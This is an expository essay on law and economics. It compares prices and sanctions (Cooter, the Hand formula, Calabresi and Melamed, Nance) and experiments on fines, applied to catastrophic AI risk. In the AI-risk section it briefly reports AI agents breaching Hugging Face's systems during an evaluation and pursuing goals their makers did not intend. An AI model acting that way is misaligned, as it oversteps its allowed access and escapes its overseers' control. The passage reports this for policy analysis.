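# Prices versus sanctions for harms that cannot be compensated

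## Damages, fines and prison: how the law discourages harm

Legal systems have two broad ways of discouraging people from harming one another. A legislature or court can permit a dangerous activity and make those who engage in it pay, or it can forbid the activity and punish those who do it. In 1984 the law and economics scholar Robert Cooter called the payment a price and the punishment a sanction. The choice between them seems to matter little for everyday accidents, because money can cover repairs to a dented car or a flooded basement. It is harder when the size or nature of a harm means that no payment could compensate for it. Legislators now face this harder choice with artificial intelligence (AI), which could cause a catastrophe.

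### Who brings the case and who gets the money

Tort law lets a person who has been harmed sue whoever caused the harm. The victim brings the case, normally after the harm has happened, and keeps the money, called damages. With a fine, a prosecutor or regulator brings the case and the money goes to the state. A fine does not require harm. For example, a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety regulation requires can be fined even if it never has a fire. Criminal punishment also comes from the state and can include prison as well as fines. It does not require harm either, since someone who shoots at another person and misses has still committed a crime.

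| | Who brings the case | What triggers it | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort damages | The victim | Harm | To the victim |
| Fine | The state | A forbidden act, or harm | To the state |
| Prison | The state | A forbidden act, or harm | Nowhere; the public pays for the prison |

Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains mainly in terms of information why some cases are left to victims and others to the police. When victims know who hurt them, it is cheaper to let them sue, with damages as their reason to come forward, than to pay public officials to find out. Victims can sometimes act before the harm occurs. For example, the neighbour of a man who keeps ferocious dogs can ask a court for an injunction, an order to get rid of them, before they bite anyone. Shavell also points out that damages and fines move purchasing power from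 one party to another, while prison uses up resources, so an economist will want a good reason for resorting to it.

### Strict liability, negligence and the Hand formula

Tort law has two basic rules for deciding when an injurer must pay, which Shavell (2008) defines in *liability for accidents*. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm he caused, however careful he was. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

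To decide how much care is due, economists of law still start from the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a New York pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break loose, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L, or B < PL.

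Hand put no figures on any of the letters, but he observed that P rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that B is a real burden because a man cannot live on a barge without ever going ashore. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, so he made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives a numerical example. An accident would cost the victim 100, and the injurer can take no care, moderate care or high care. The last two columns show what the injurer can expect to spend under each rule if courts set due care at the moderate level.

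| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the chance of losing 100 by five percentage points, which is worth 5, so it is required under the formula. High care costs another 3 but saves only 2 more, so it is not required. Moderate care therefore has the lowest total cost to society, although it leaves a one in ten chance of an accident, which high care would reduce. In this calculation, P has to stand for the part of the risk that the precaution removes, which is the whole risk only when the precaution is perfect.

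Without liability, the injurer would take no care, because care costs him 3 and the benefit goes to somebody else. Liability adds to his costs what economists call expected liability, which is the amount he would have to pay multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 counts as $10,000 to a person who is indifferent to risk, while a person who dislikes risk will find it a stronger deterrent than a certain $10,000. Under strict liability, the injurer's expected liability equals the victim's expected loss, so his own costs match the costs to society. He has then internalised the harm, meaning that he bears it and so weighs it in deciding what to do.

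Expected liability falls when injurers sometimes escape paying. If victims can trace a polluter only half the time and damages equal the harm, the polluter can expect to pay for only half the harm it causes. Shavell gives the standard correction, which is to divide the harm by the probability of liability. In this example, the polluter should pay twice the harm when traced.

Both rules lead the injurer in the example to take moderate care, but they differ in two ways. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the loss, while under negligence it must also work out what each precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked. The rules also differ in how they affect the decision to undertake the activity at all. Under negligence, a careful injurer spends 3 each time, while the activity costs society 13. If he gains 8 from it, he will carry on, although society would be better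 off if he stopped. Under strict liability he would face the full 13 and stop. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that courts find difficult to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. This is probably a serious gap for AI, because a judge can assess whether a company tested a model properly much more easily than whether the company should have built it.

### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

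In these calculations, an injury is one cost among others, whether or not the victim would ever have agreed to it. Consent matters much more in Guido Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They argued that when two people's interests conflict, the state must first decide who has the entitlement, for example the neighbour who wants silence or the one who wants to make noise. It must then decide how to protect that entitlement, and they distinguished three ways of doing so.

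Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. A house normally has this protection, so its owner may refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or destroy the thing without the holder's consent if he pays a value that a state body has set. A government can take the same house for a road this way, even if the owner would have demanded more. Inalienability bars the transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller, as with a ban on selling kidneys. The same thing can fall under different rules in different situations. A country that bans the sale of kidneys will probably still award damages to someone who loses a kidney in a car crash.

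Accident law uses liability rules because property rules would be impractical. Under a property rule, a driver would have to find everyone he might injure and buy their permission in advance, which is impossible, so the rule would amount to a ban on driving. Under a liability rule, a court values the harm after the accident, in place of the bargain that the driver and victim could not have made.

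Calabresi and Melamed also gave reasons for forbidding a transaction outright, two of which matter a good deal for catastrophes. First, if a landowner's sale to a polluter would harm a great many neighbours, the state could tax the sale by the amount of their losses. But if the losses are so large that no buyer would ever pay the tax, a ban has the same effect and the state need not calculate them. The second reason applies where no acceptable, objective measure of the harm exists. The state then cannot set the right charge, and must either ignore the harm or prohibit what causes it. They had chiefly in mind the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery or sell a kidney, though they thought the point could hold for other harms. In discussing pollution, they mentioned the fear that future generations may inherit a dangerous environment that they cannot restore.

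Calabresi and Melamed also used their scheme to answer a question that, they reported, beginning law students ask, which is why the law does not simply charge a robber the value of what he took. Part of the reason is that the police do not catch every thief, so a charge equal to the value would fall short on average. But Calabresi and Melamed thought the penalty should exceed the value even if the police caught every thief. A court can only approximate what a thing is worth to its owner, and a thief's willingness to pay the court's figure does not show that he values the thing more than the owner does. If he could settle by paying that figure, he would have converted the owner's property rule into a liability rule on his own authority. To deter this, the penalty must include what they called an "undefinable kicker" on top of the value. A careless driver does not owe this extra amount because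 he could not bargain with a victim he could not identify, whereas the thief knew what he wanted and who owned it, and could have made an offer.

A man who sets a spring gun to kill or maim trespassers falls in between. Like a thief, he knows what he is doing, but he could not have bargained with his victim beforehand because he did not know who it would be. Calabresi and Melamed defended criminal punishment for him, and also punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and go to the victim. They assumed that the benefit of such a trap is not worth the harm. Because no court can value that harm accurately, they preferred to err by charging too much.

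The judge and economist Richard Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, agreed with much of this, arguing that criminal law mainly stops people from bypassing voluntary exchange where exchange would have been easy. But he explained prison by the fact that damages high enough to deter would often exceed what the offender could pay. The two explanations differ for a rich offender. If thieves' poverty were the only problem, a large enough payment would suffice for a wealthy thief. Calabresi and Melamed's surcharge applies to rich and poor alike, but their argument allows it to be money.

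### Catastrophic AI risk

Statutes set their own thresholds for what counts as an AI catastrophe. When the choice is between charging for harm and forbidding the conduct that causes it, the term can cover mass death, loss of human control over AI, or damage beyond what any company could pay.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by AI experts and public figures, addresses the most extreme form of mass death and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Official definitions of loss of control differ. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a United Nations press release, applies the term whenever people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*,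 reserve it for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The stricter definition suits the word "catastrophic" better, because the UN panel was writing about AI agents that people did manage to stop after they breached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

In the Hand formula's terms, the loss L from the worst AI outcomes is enormous, but experts disagree about its probability P. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. By September the UN panel had concluded that the three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: the AI had a goal its makers did not intend, it could act on that goal, and its surroundings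 let it do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

Damage can exceed any company's means even when few people die. For example, a cyberattack by AI agents that shut down a country's power grid for weeks might cost more than the developer owns. Lawyers call injurers judgment-proof when they have too few assets to pay the damages they might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) points out that large firms, as well as individuals, can be judgment-proof.

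Calabresi and Melamed's reasons support both a liability rule and a ban here. Like the driver, an AI developer cannot bargain in advance with everyone it might harm, which favours a liability rule. But the harm from a catastrophe may be impossible to value, or more than anyone would pay, and they gave those as reasons for a ban. Should the law charge a developer for creating such a risk and let it go ahead if it pays, or forbid creating the risk and punish anyone who does so anyway?

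## Cooter's distinction between a price and a sanction

Legal philosophers have traditionally described law as commands backed by threats, while economists tend to treat it as a list of official prices for behaviour that harms other people. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) tried to join the two views because he thought each missed something. He thought lawyers overlook that officials cannot regulate an economy efficiently by giving orders, and economists overlook that some misbehaviour ought not to be for sale, even to people willing to pay for it. The Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 set of digests from the magazine *Regulation*, summarises his argument.

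Cooter defines a price as money the law requires for doing what it permits, and a sanction as a detriment, monetary or otherwise, that the law imposes for doing what it forbids. A $30 parking meter fee is a price, but a $30 ticket for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction, even though the driver loses the same amount. According to Cooter, officials should use prices to make people take account of the costs they impose on others, and sanctions "to deter people from doing what is wrong".

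Some laws are hard to classify, so Cooter offered a test. A price usually depends on how much harm someone did and not on their state of mind, because its only purpose is to make them bear the cost of the harm. A sanction usually depends on state of mind and need not depend on the harm. A parking meter charges an absent-minded driver and a defiant one the same amount, whereas a killer's sentence depends heavily on whether he meant to kill, even though the harm is the same. In their later textbook, *Law & Economics*, Cooter and Ulen rank conduct on a scale that runs from careful through negligent, reckless and intentional to cruel. They draw the line between civil wrongs and crimes at the step from reckless to intentional.

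Prices and sanctions also differ in how large they need to be. Cooter and Ulen imagine a thief who breaks a car window that costs $100 and steals a radio worth $75. Compensating the owner perfectly takes $175, but removing the thief's gain, which they call perfect disgorgement, takes only $75. Any payment above $75 is a punishment, because the thief would then prefer not to have stolen the radio. So a price should match the victim's loss, while a sanction has to exceed the offender's gain. This matters most when the gain is larger than the loss. Someone who gains $300 by doing $175 of damage will pay a price of $175 and go ahead. Even if the police always catch him, only a sanction of more than $300 will stop him.

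### Why costs jump at the legal standard

Cooter bases his theory of how people respond to prices and sanctions on how their legal costs change with their behaviour. Suppose a motorway has a speed limit of 70 miles an hour and the police fine everyone who exceeds it $200. A driver pays nothing at 70 and $200 at 71. Now suppose the government abolishes the limit and instead charges $2 for each mile an hour above 50. A driver who speeds up from 70 to 71 now pays $42 instead of $40.

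Under the speed limit, the fine is more than enough to keep most drivers at 70, so they would stay there if it were $180 or $220, or if the police caught slightly fewer speeders. But if the government lowers the limit to 60, most of them will slow down. Under the charge, many drivers have settled on a speed at which going any faster is not quite worth another $2, so they will slow down a little if the charge rises to $2.20. As the Cato Institute digest puts it in economists' terms, behaviour is more elastic with respect to prices than to sanctions. The argument assumes that sanctions are typically larger than they need to be to deter most people, so it would not apply to a $5 speeding fine.

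Cooter classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. Under strict liability, the law forbids no level of care, and each small increase in care slightly reduces an injurer's expected liability. Under negligence, the law requires a certain level of care. *An Economic Theory of Tort Law*, a chapter of the same textbook, calls the levels below it the forbidden zone and the rest the permitted zone. The injurer's costs jump at the boundary because he owes damages if he takes less care than required and nothing otherwise.

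Negligence, however, does not fit Cooter's own test neatly. Ordinary damages for negligence depend on the harm, as a price does, and someone who was slightly careless owes the same as someone who was very careless for the same harm. Negligence counts as a sanction because liability jumps when care falls below the legal standard and the injurer is judged to have fallen short of what he owed other people.

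### How much testing a firm will buy

An example shows how much difference the jump makes. A firm is deciding how much to test a product before selling it. Each unit of testing costs $1m, and with x units the expected harm to other people is $100m/(x + 1). The expected harm is therefore $100m with no testing, $50m with one unit, and $10m with nine.

The ninth unit is worth buying because it costs $1m and reduces the expected harm by $1.1m, from $11.1m to $10m. The tenth would reduce it by only $0.9m, so it is not worth buying. Nine units therefore give the lowest total cost to society, $19m, with $9m for testing and $10m in expected harm.

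The table gives the firm's own expected costs, in millions of dollars, under a price and under a negligence standard of nine units. For now, the assumption is that a negligent firm pays for all the harm its product causes.

| Units of testing | Expected harm | Price, full damages | Price, half damages | Negligence, full damages | Negligence, half damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
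| 3 | 25 | 28 | 15.5 | 28 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 13.1 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 13.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 15 | 15 |

Under a full price, the firm buys nine units of testing, because its costs are the same as society's. If courts set damages at half the harm, each unit saves the firm only half as much, and it stops at about six. Under the negligence rule, the firm's costs fall by about $10m when it moves from eight units to nine, so it buys nine. It still buys nine when damages are half the harm, because complying costs $9m, while buying six units would cost an expected $13.1m in all.

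This tolerance has a limit. If damages fall to a quarter of the harm, the firm can buy four units for $4m and expect to pay $5m in damages, which costs it as much as complying. If damages fall any further, the firm drops from nine units to fewer than four all at once. Under a price, care would instead fall gradually as damages fell.

Errors in the standard, by contrast, can raise the combined cost of testing and harm. If the court wrongly requires 15 units, the firm can obey for $15m, or it can disobey, buy nine units and pay for the harm, at a total of $19m. It obeys, and testing and harm together cost society about $2.3m more than necessary. If the court requires 25 units, disobeying is cheaper, so the firm ignores the standard and buys nine. If the court requires only four units, the firm buys four and leaves $20m of expected harm.

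| Rule | Units bought, full damages | Units bought, half damages |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 9 | 6 |
| Negligence, standard of 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Negligence, standard of 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Negligence, standard of 25 | 9 | 6 |

A price is sensitive to errors in the amount, while a sanction is sensitive to errors in the standard. For prices, only consistent errors matter much. The University of Wisconsin's *ECON 522* course notes point out that courts that award too much in some cases and too little in others leave the incentive unchanged if they are right on average, because injurers respond to the damages they expect. The row for a standard of 15 also shows that the two kinds of error can combine. The firm obeys that standard if damages are correct, but if damages are only half the harm, it stops obeying the standard and tests less than it should.

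### When the jump disappears

These results depend on what a negligent firm has to pay for. A footnote in *An Economic Theory of Tort Law* gives the example of a railway that fails to fit a filter to catch its engines' sparks. The railway's costs jump at the legal standard if courts make it pay for every fire its sparks cause, but not if they make it pay only for the fires a filter would have prevented.

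Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, describes a disagreement among legal scholars over how much a negligent injurer pays. Calfee, Craswell and Goetz assumed that he pays for all the harm, while Kahan and Grady assumed that he pays only for the harm that due care would have prevented. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose that the best height is ten feet but every court mistakenly requires eleven. If the owner builds to ten feet and a ball flies over at twenty feet and hits someone, the missing foot made no difference, so it seems reasonable that he should not pay. The extra foot would then save him only the cost of injuries from balls that fly between ten and eleven feet. Since ten feet is the best height, those injuries cost less than the extra foot does, and he will build to ten feet despite the courts' mistake.

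The same reasoning changes the testing example. Suppose the court requires 15 units and charges a negligent firm only for harm that 15 units would have prevented. About $6.3m of expected harm would have remained even with 15 units, so the firm no longer pays for that part. Its cost at nine units falls from $19m to about $12.8m. Obeying would cost $15m, so the firm buys nine units.

This protects the firm from an excessive standard but also removes the protection against low damages. With a correct standard of nine units and damages set at half of the preventable harm, the firm can buy six units for $6m and expect to pay about $2.1m in damages, a total of about $8.1m. Complying costs $9m, so the firm buys six, as it would under a price. Without the jump, errors in the amount of damages have much the same effect under a negligence rule as under strict liability.

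Schwartz finds Kahan and Grady's account more persuasive in principle, but thinks courts may follow it only when they can separate the harm that due care would have prevented from the harm that would have happened anyway. It is easy to tell from a cricket ball's height whether a higher fence would have stopped it. It is much harder to tell whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if the car had been going ten miles an hour slower, and courts often ignore the question and award damages for all the harm. A court might well do the same if it had to decide whether a fifteenth round of tests would have caught a particular fault, and the jump in liability would then remain.

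### When nobody is sure where the line is

So far, the firm has known what the court would require. Suppose instead that it thinks the court is equally likely to require 6, 9 or 12 units, and that it will again owe damages for all the harm if it falls short. If it buys 9, it has a one in three chance of having to cover $10m of expected harm, so its total expected cost is about $12.3m. If it buys 12, it pays $12m and will owe no damages. It therefore buys 12, even though the standard is correct on average.

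Schwartz reports that this tendency towards too much care generally prevails unless decision-makers' views vary greatly. The same happens in the example if the possible standards are 2, 9 and 16, because complete safety then costs $16m and the firm goes back to 9. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* likewise argues that even small, symmetric errors in applying the Hand formula distort care substantially, and treats this as a reason for strict liability. It adds that victims can also take care, which is a reason for keeping negligence.

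Cooter has applied the idea to police officers, whom people can sue for violating their rights. Cooter and Gilbert (2022), in *Public Law and Economics*, show that if the legal standard were clear and courts made no mistakes, officers would take exactly the precautions the law required. When the standard is unclear, they take too many, perhaps by not making arrests they should make. American courts have responded with qualified immunity, which protects an officer unless he violated a clearly established right. This lets officers take less care without being held liable. Critics think the standard is now so low that officers can be reckless without any risk of losing a lawsuit, while supporters think it is about right. Both sides are arguing about where the standard should be set, as Cooter's theory would lead one to expect with a sanction.

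### Choosing by what officials can find out

Because errors affect the two instruments differently, Cooter made the choice between them depend on what officials can learn more easily. They should set a price if that is the external costs of an activity, and impose a sanction if it is how people ought to carry the activity out.

The advantage of a price is clearest when injurers' costs of precaution differ. Suppose that three firms pose the same danger, but a unit of testing costs the first $4m, the second $1m and the third $250,000. The best amounts of testing are 4, 9 and 19 units respectively. If each firm has to pay for the harm it causes, each will choose its own best amount, and the court does not need to know what testing costs. A single standard of nine units would be right for only the second firm.

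Cooter's rule also covers the opposite case, in which officials know what people should do but cannot measure the harm. For example, a court can be confident that surgeons should sterilise their instruments even if it doesn't know how much harm each infection will cause, and it may never be able to trace an infection to a particular operation. Requiring sterilisation and punishing surgeons who skip it makes more sense than charging them for each infection.

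The difficulty is that the right behaviour normally depends on the size of the harm. In the testing example, officials based the standard of nine units on an expected harm of $100m without testing. If they had thought the figure was $50m, they would have required about six units and the firm would have obeyed. A sanction therefore protects against undervaluing harm only when the standard rests on something more reliable than the faulty estimate, such as long experience in the industry, or when the precaution costs so little that any plausible estimate would justify it. The digest allows for this, since it refers to officials who know the best behaviour in general but cannot measure the harm in particular cases.

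Calabresi and Melamed argue for forbidding conduct whose harm nobody can value objectively. This is close to an extreme case of Cooter's rule, because officials may then have nothing to go on but a rough idea of what people should do. The rule helps less when officials know neither the harm nor the right behaviour, as may be true of advanced AI.

### Nance's four laws

Cooter's sanction applies to forbidden conduct and makes costs jump. In *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, Dale Nance (1997) used two pairs of laws to show that each feature can occur without the other. In the first pair, both laws make negligent people pay for the harm they cause, but one forbids negligence while the other permits it if they pay. In the second pair, both laws make anyone who discharges a substance pay $5,000 an ounce, but one forbids the discharge while the other permits it.

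| | Costs jump at a line | Costs rise smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids the conduct | Negligence is an offence, and offenders pay for the harm | Discharge is an offence, and offenders pay $5,000 an ounce |
| The law permits the conduct | Anyone may be negligent if he pays for the harm | Anyone may discharge if he pays $5,000 an ounce |

Only the top left and bottom right of the table match Cooter's account, but the other two combinations are also plausible. If the fine for speeding were $2 for each mile an hour above the limit, going slightly over would cost very little but would still be illegal. A car tax that rises in bands jumps at each threshold, but nobody thinks it is wrong to buy a car in a higher band.

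This is a serious problem for Cooter's definitions because he defines a sanction by what the law forbids but derives most of his predictions from the jump. The firm in the testing example would still buy nine units if the legislature rewrote the negligence rule as permission to test less and pay damages. If the firm cares only about money, its sensitivity to errors in the amount or the standard depends only on the payments. The word "forbidden" can change its behaviour only if the people who run it care about obeying the law or about what others will think of them if they don't. Experiments on fines have looked at whether people respond to the wording as well as the amount.

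It seems best to keep Cooter's definitions and treat the jump as a common but not necessary feature of sanctions. His central complaint was that economists had no place for conduct that should not be for sale. A jump does not distinguish such conduct, because a legislature can also put jumps into a tax. Nance separates guidance rules, which settle what people may do, from enforcement rules, which settle what officials do to those who disobey. In each of his pairs, the payments are the same but the guidance differs.

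### The bad man and the profitable violation

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, described someone who would see no difference within Nance's pairs. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares about what the courts will do to him, not about right and wrong. Holmes asked what difference it makes to such a man whether the state fines him or taxes him the same sum for doing something. He thought it would matter only if the law attached some further disadvantage to forbidden acts, and he could think of only two, which he considered minor. Courts would not enforce a contract to do something illegal, and a wrongdoer who had paid all the damages could not make his partners in the wrong pay their share.

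There are more such disadvantages today. For example, American companies can generally deduct damages, but not fines, from their taxable income. Even a bad man would therefore care somewhat which kind of payment he faced.

*The Economic Approach to Law*, a textbook that treats damages, fines and prison as implicit prices, presents Holmes as a forerunner of this approach. But Holmes used the bad man's attitude to help lawyers predict what courts would do, without recommending that attitude. He thought moral language made such predictions harder.

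Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, came much closer to recommending it. They argued that managers who fight a takeover by suing the bidder under antitrust law are defending their own positions when they should be serving the shareholders. In a passage that Nance quotes, they also claimed that managers have no general duty to obey economic regulations. They held that the penalty shows how much the legislature wants firms to sacrifice to comply, and that managers not only may but should break a rule when doing so brings in more than the penalty costs.

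Nance's answer relies on his distinction between rules that guide conduct and rules that enforce that guidance. A prohibition is guidance addressed to everyone, and a mild penalty does not turn it into an offer. Legislators may keep a penalty low because they expect most firms to obey without much threat, or because they worry about punishing honest mistakes too harshly. Neither reason implies that they find the conduct acceptable at that price, and they could have enacted a charge if they had wanted to sell permission.

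Easterbrook and Fischel's argument also has a weakness on its own economic terms, because it works only if the penalty is set as a price. Suppose a factory can save $200,000 by leaving out a filter that the law requires. Doing so causes $1m of harm and carries a $1m fine. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is only $100,000, so the violation is profitable even though the harm exceeds the saving by $800,000. Shavell's correction would raise the fine to $10m and make the violation unprofitable. A manager who reads an uncorrected fine as the legislature's valuation of the harm will therefore break the rule when he should not.

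Some profitable violations leave society better off. In the testing example, a firm that ignores a mistaken standard of 25 units and pays for the harm saves society nearly $10m. And few people would be outraged by a delivery company that budgets for parking tickets. But a rule that managers should break the law whenever it is profitable treats these cases the same as the missing filter, and it also affects firms that comply. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* points out that obeying a costly law is arguably an unfair burden when competition is tight and rivals accept light penalties as a cost of doing business.

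Even Easterbrook and Fischel did not think every penalty was a price. They set aside laws against violence and other acts thought wrong in themselves. A law that requires companies to test AI models before release resembles the economic regulation they had in mind, but if its purpose is to prevent mass death, it has at least as much in common with the laws they set aside.

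## Whether people treat a penalty as a price

Nance's paired laws will have different effects only if people respond to the prohibition as well as to the payment. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from small experiments on parents and students. In the best-known study, a fine made people behave worse.

### Late parents in Haifa

Parents at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, had to collect their children by four in the afternoon. When they came late, a teacher had to stay behind, but the contract mentioned no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals at ten private centres over 20 weeks in 1998. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. In week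 17 the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres, more than doubling on average, and did not fall when the fine ended.

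Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. In the first, parents did not know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and still believed this after the fine ended. In the second, the fine changed how parents saw lateness. They had thought of the teacher as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse, but now thought of her as selling extra childcare, and felt free to buy as much as they wanted.

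If the first explanation is right, the parents behaved much as an economist would predict, because the fine replaced a vague threat with a small, certain cost and so lowered the penalty they expected. A legislature could make the same mistake by setting a low maximum fine for conduct that a company had feared would bring a much worse penalty. The fine weakened a moral motive only if the second explanation is right. On either explanation, parents treated the payment as a price even though the centres' notice called it a fine.

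Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied a fine that seems to have worked. In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. The fine ranged from €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour, depending on the family's income. Late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96. The 2012 estimate is rough because it relies on records from only 11 centres, and the study had no centres without the fine for comparison.

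The town had also spent a year consulting parents and staff about the scheme, and it justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. It warned that it might exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, but did not specify when. Parents therefore still had something worse than the fine to worry about, which the parents in Haifa may no longer have had. We cannot tell which of these features made the difference.

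### Punishment as a statement

According to the expressive theory of law, a penalty also carries a message. Feldman and Teichman, in *Are All ‘Legal Dollars’ Created Equal?*, trace part of this theory to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who in 1965 distinguished penalties, which work much like prices, from punishments, which also express resentment and indignation at what someone did. Similarly, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a fine implies that the payer has broken a duty, while a tax of the same amount does not.

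The theory holds that the state ought to condemn wrongs, whether or not doing so prevents any. Experiments cannot settle that moral claim. The theory also predicts that fewer people will do something if the law condemns it than if the law merely charges for it, even when the cost to them is the same.

People might not treat a penalty as a price for at least two reasons. The legal scholar Richard McAdams, quoted in *Hard labor in the lab* (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018), argued that law changes behaviour by signalling a community's attitudes. People may then obey because they learn that others disapprove. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a legal duty excludes some considerations from a person's reasoning. Someone who accepts such a duty does not weigh the benefits of disobeying against the penalty, so the size of the penalty should not matter to him, whereas the size of a price should. Bregant,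 Caruso and Shaw (2019) conclude from earlier research that even legal rules with only nominal sanctions seem to influence behaviour, which would fit either account.

### The same sum as a fee, damages or a fine

The study in Haifa compared a fine with no payment, but testing the prediction requires keeping the payment the same and changing what it means. Feldman and Teichman asked 420 students at two Israeli universities to imagine that they owned a fertiliser factory beside a lake. Filling a new order would mean dumping a chemical that raised the costs of a neighbouring factory but harmed nobody else. Any payment was 100,000 shekels, about $25,000. The versions differed in whether the money went to the neighbour or the state, whether the owner paid before or after, and whether a later payment was certain or only possible. The table shows how willing the students were to fill the order,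 on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Paid in advance | Certain payment afterwards | Possible payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the neighbour | 6.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| To the state | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The students were about one point less willing on average when the money went to the state. Their willingness averaged 5.0 with a licence fee paid to the state in advance and 3.9 with a certain fine afterwards, the comparison closest to Cooter's distinction between a price and a sanction. The students also thought the dumping much less lawful if it led to a fine. They rated it 8.2 on a ten-point scale of unlawfulness with the certain fine and 3.4 with the licence.

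An owner who cared only about money should prefer a possible payment to a certain one of the same size. But the students were, if anything, slightly less willing to go ahead when the payment was only possible. Feldman and Teichman suggest that people associate the risk of getting caught with wrongdoing, though they admit that a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the result.

These effects on willingness were small. Who received the money explained about 3 percent of the variation in the students' answers, and the timing and certainty of payment together explained about 2 percent. When Feldman and Teichman combined the answers for both recipients, the difference between paying in advance and a certain payment afterwards was not statistically significant. The students also knew the factory was imaginary, and may have wanted to appear decent.

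Feldman and Teichman conclude that if lawmakers want less of an activity even when it is profitable, they can make the payment look as little like a price as possible. This may deter people without raising the amount, which is relevant to developers who could not pay for a catastrophe. But they warn against applying their results to harms that nobody can measure or fully compensate, such as most bodily injuries. In their scenario, the payment could fully compensate the neighbour. They expect that people would find it harder to see a payment as a price if it could not fully compensate the victim, but they did not test this.

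In *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*, Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) measured how punctually people arrived for an experiment after being told they would be fined for lateness. The researchers described the fine as either compensation or punishment, and said they would collect it either privately or publicly. Compared with people who faced no fine, participants were more punctual only when the fine was described as punishment rather than compensation, and when it was to be collected publicly rather than privately. In a follow-up study with imaginary scenarios, a fine that people saw as compensation was more likely to make lateness seem less wrong. The effect of public collection is harder to interpret because being fined publicly is also embarrassing.

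Later experiments have given less consistent results. In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) let participants take money from another person and imposed a penalty of the same value either as a fee beforehand or as a fine afterwards. The fee significantly reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. This is contrary to the expressive theory, which predicts that the fine would deter more. Perhaps having to pay first made the cost harder to ignore.

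Researchers also disagree about who should receive the money. *Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (2022) reports an experiment in which fines deterred people more when enforcers kept the proceeds than when society received them, although offenders stood to lose the same amount. In *The motive matters*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2024) also kept outcomes the same for the people facing punishment, but varied whether the scheme could benefit the punisher or a third party. They found that self-serving punishment was more likely to backfire. The expressive theory would predict roughly this, since a punisher who profits may seem to be collecting money rather than condemning a wrong, but the 2022 result goes against that prediction.

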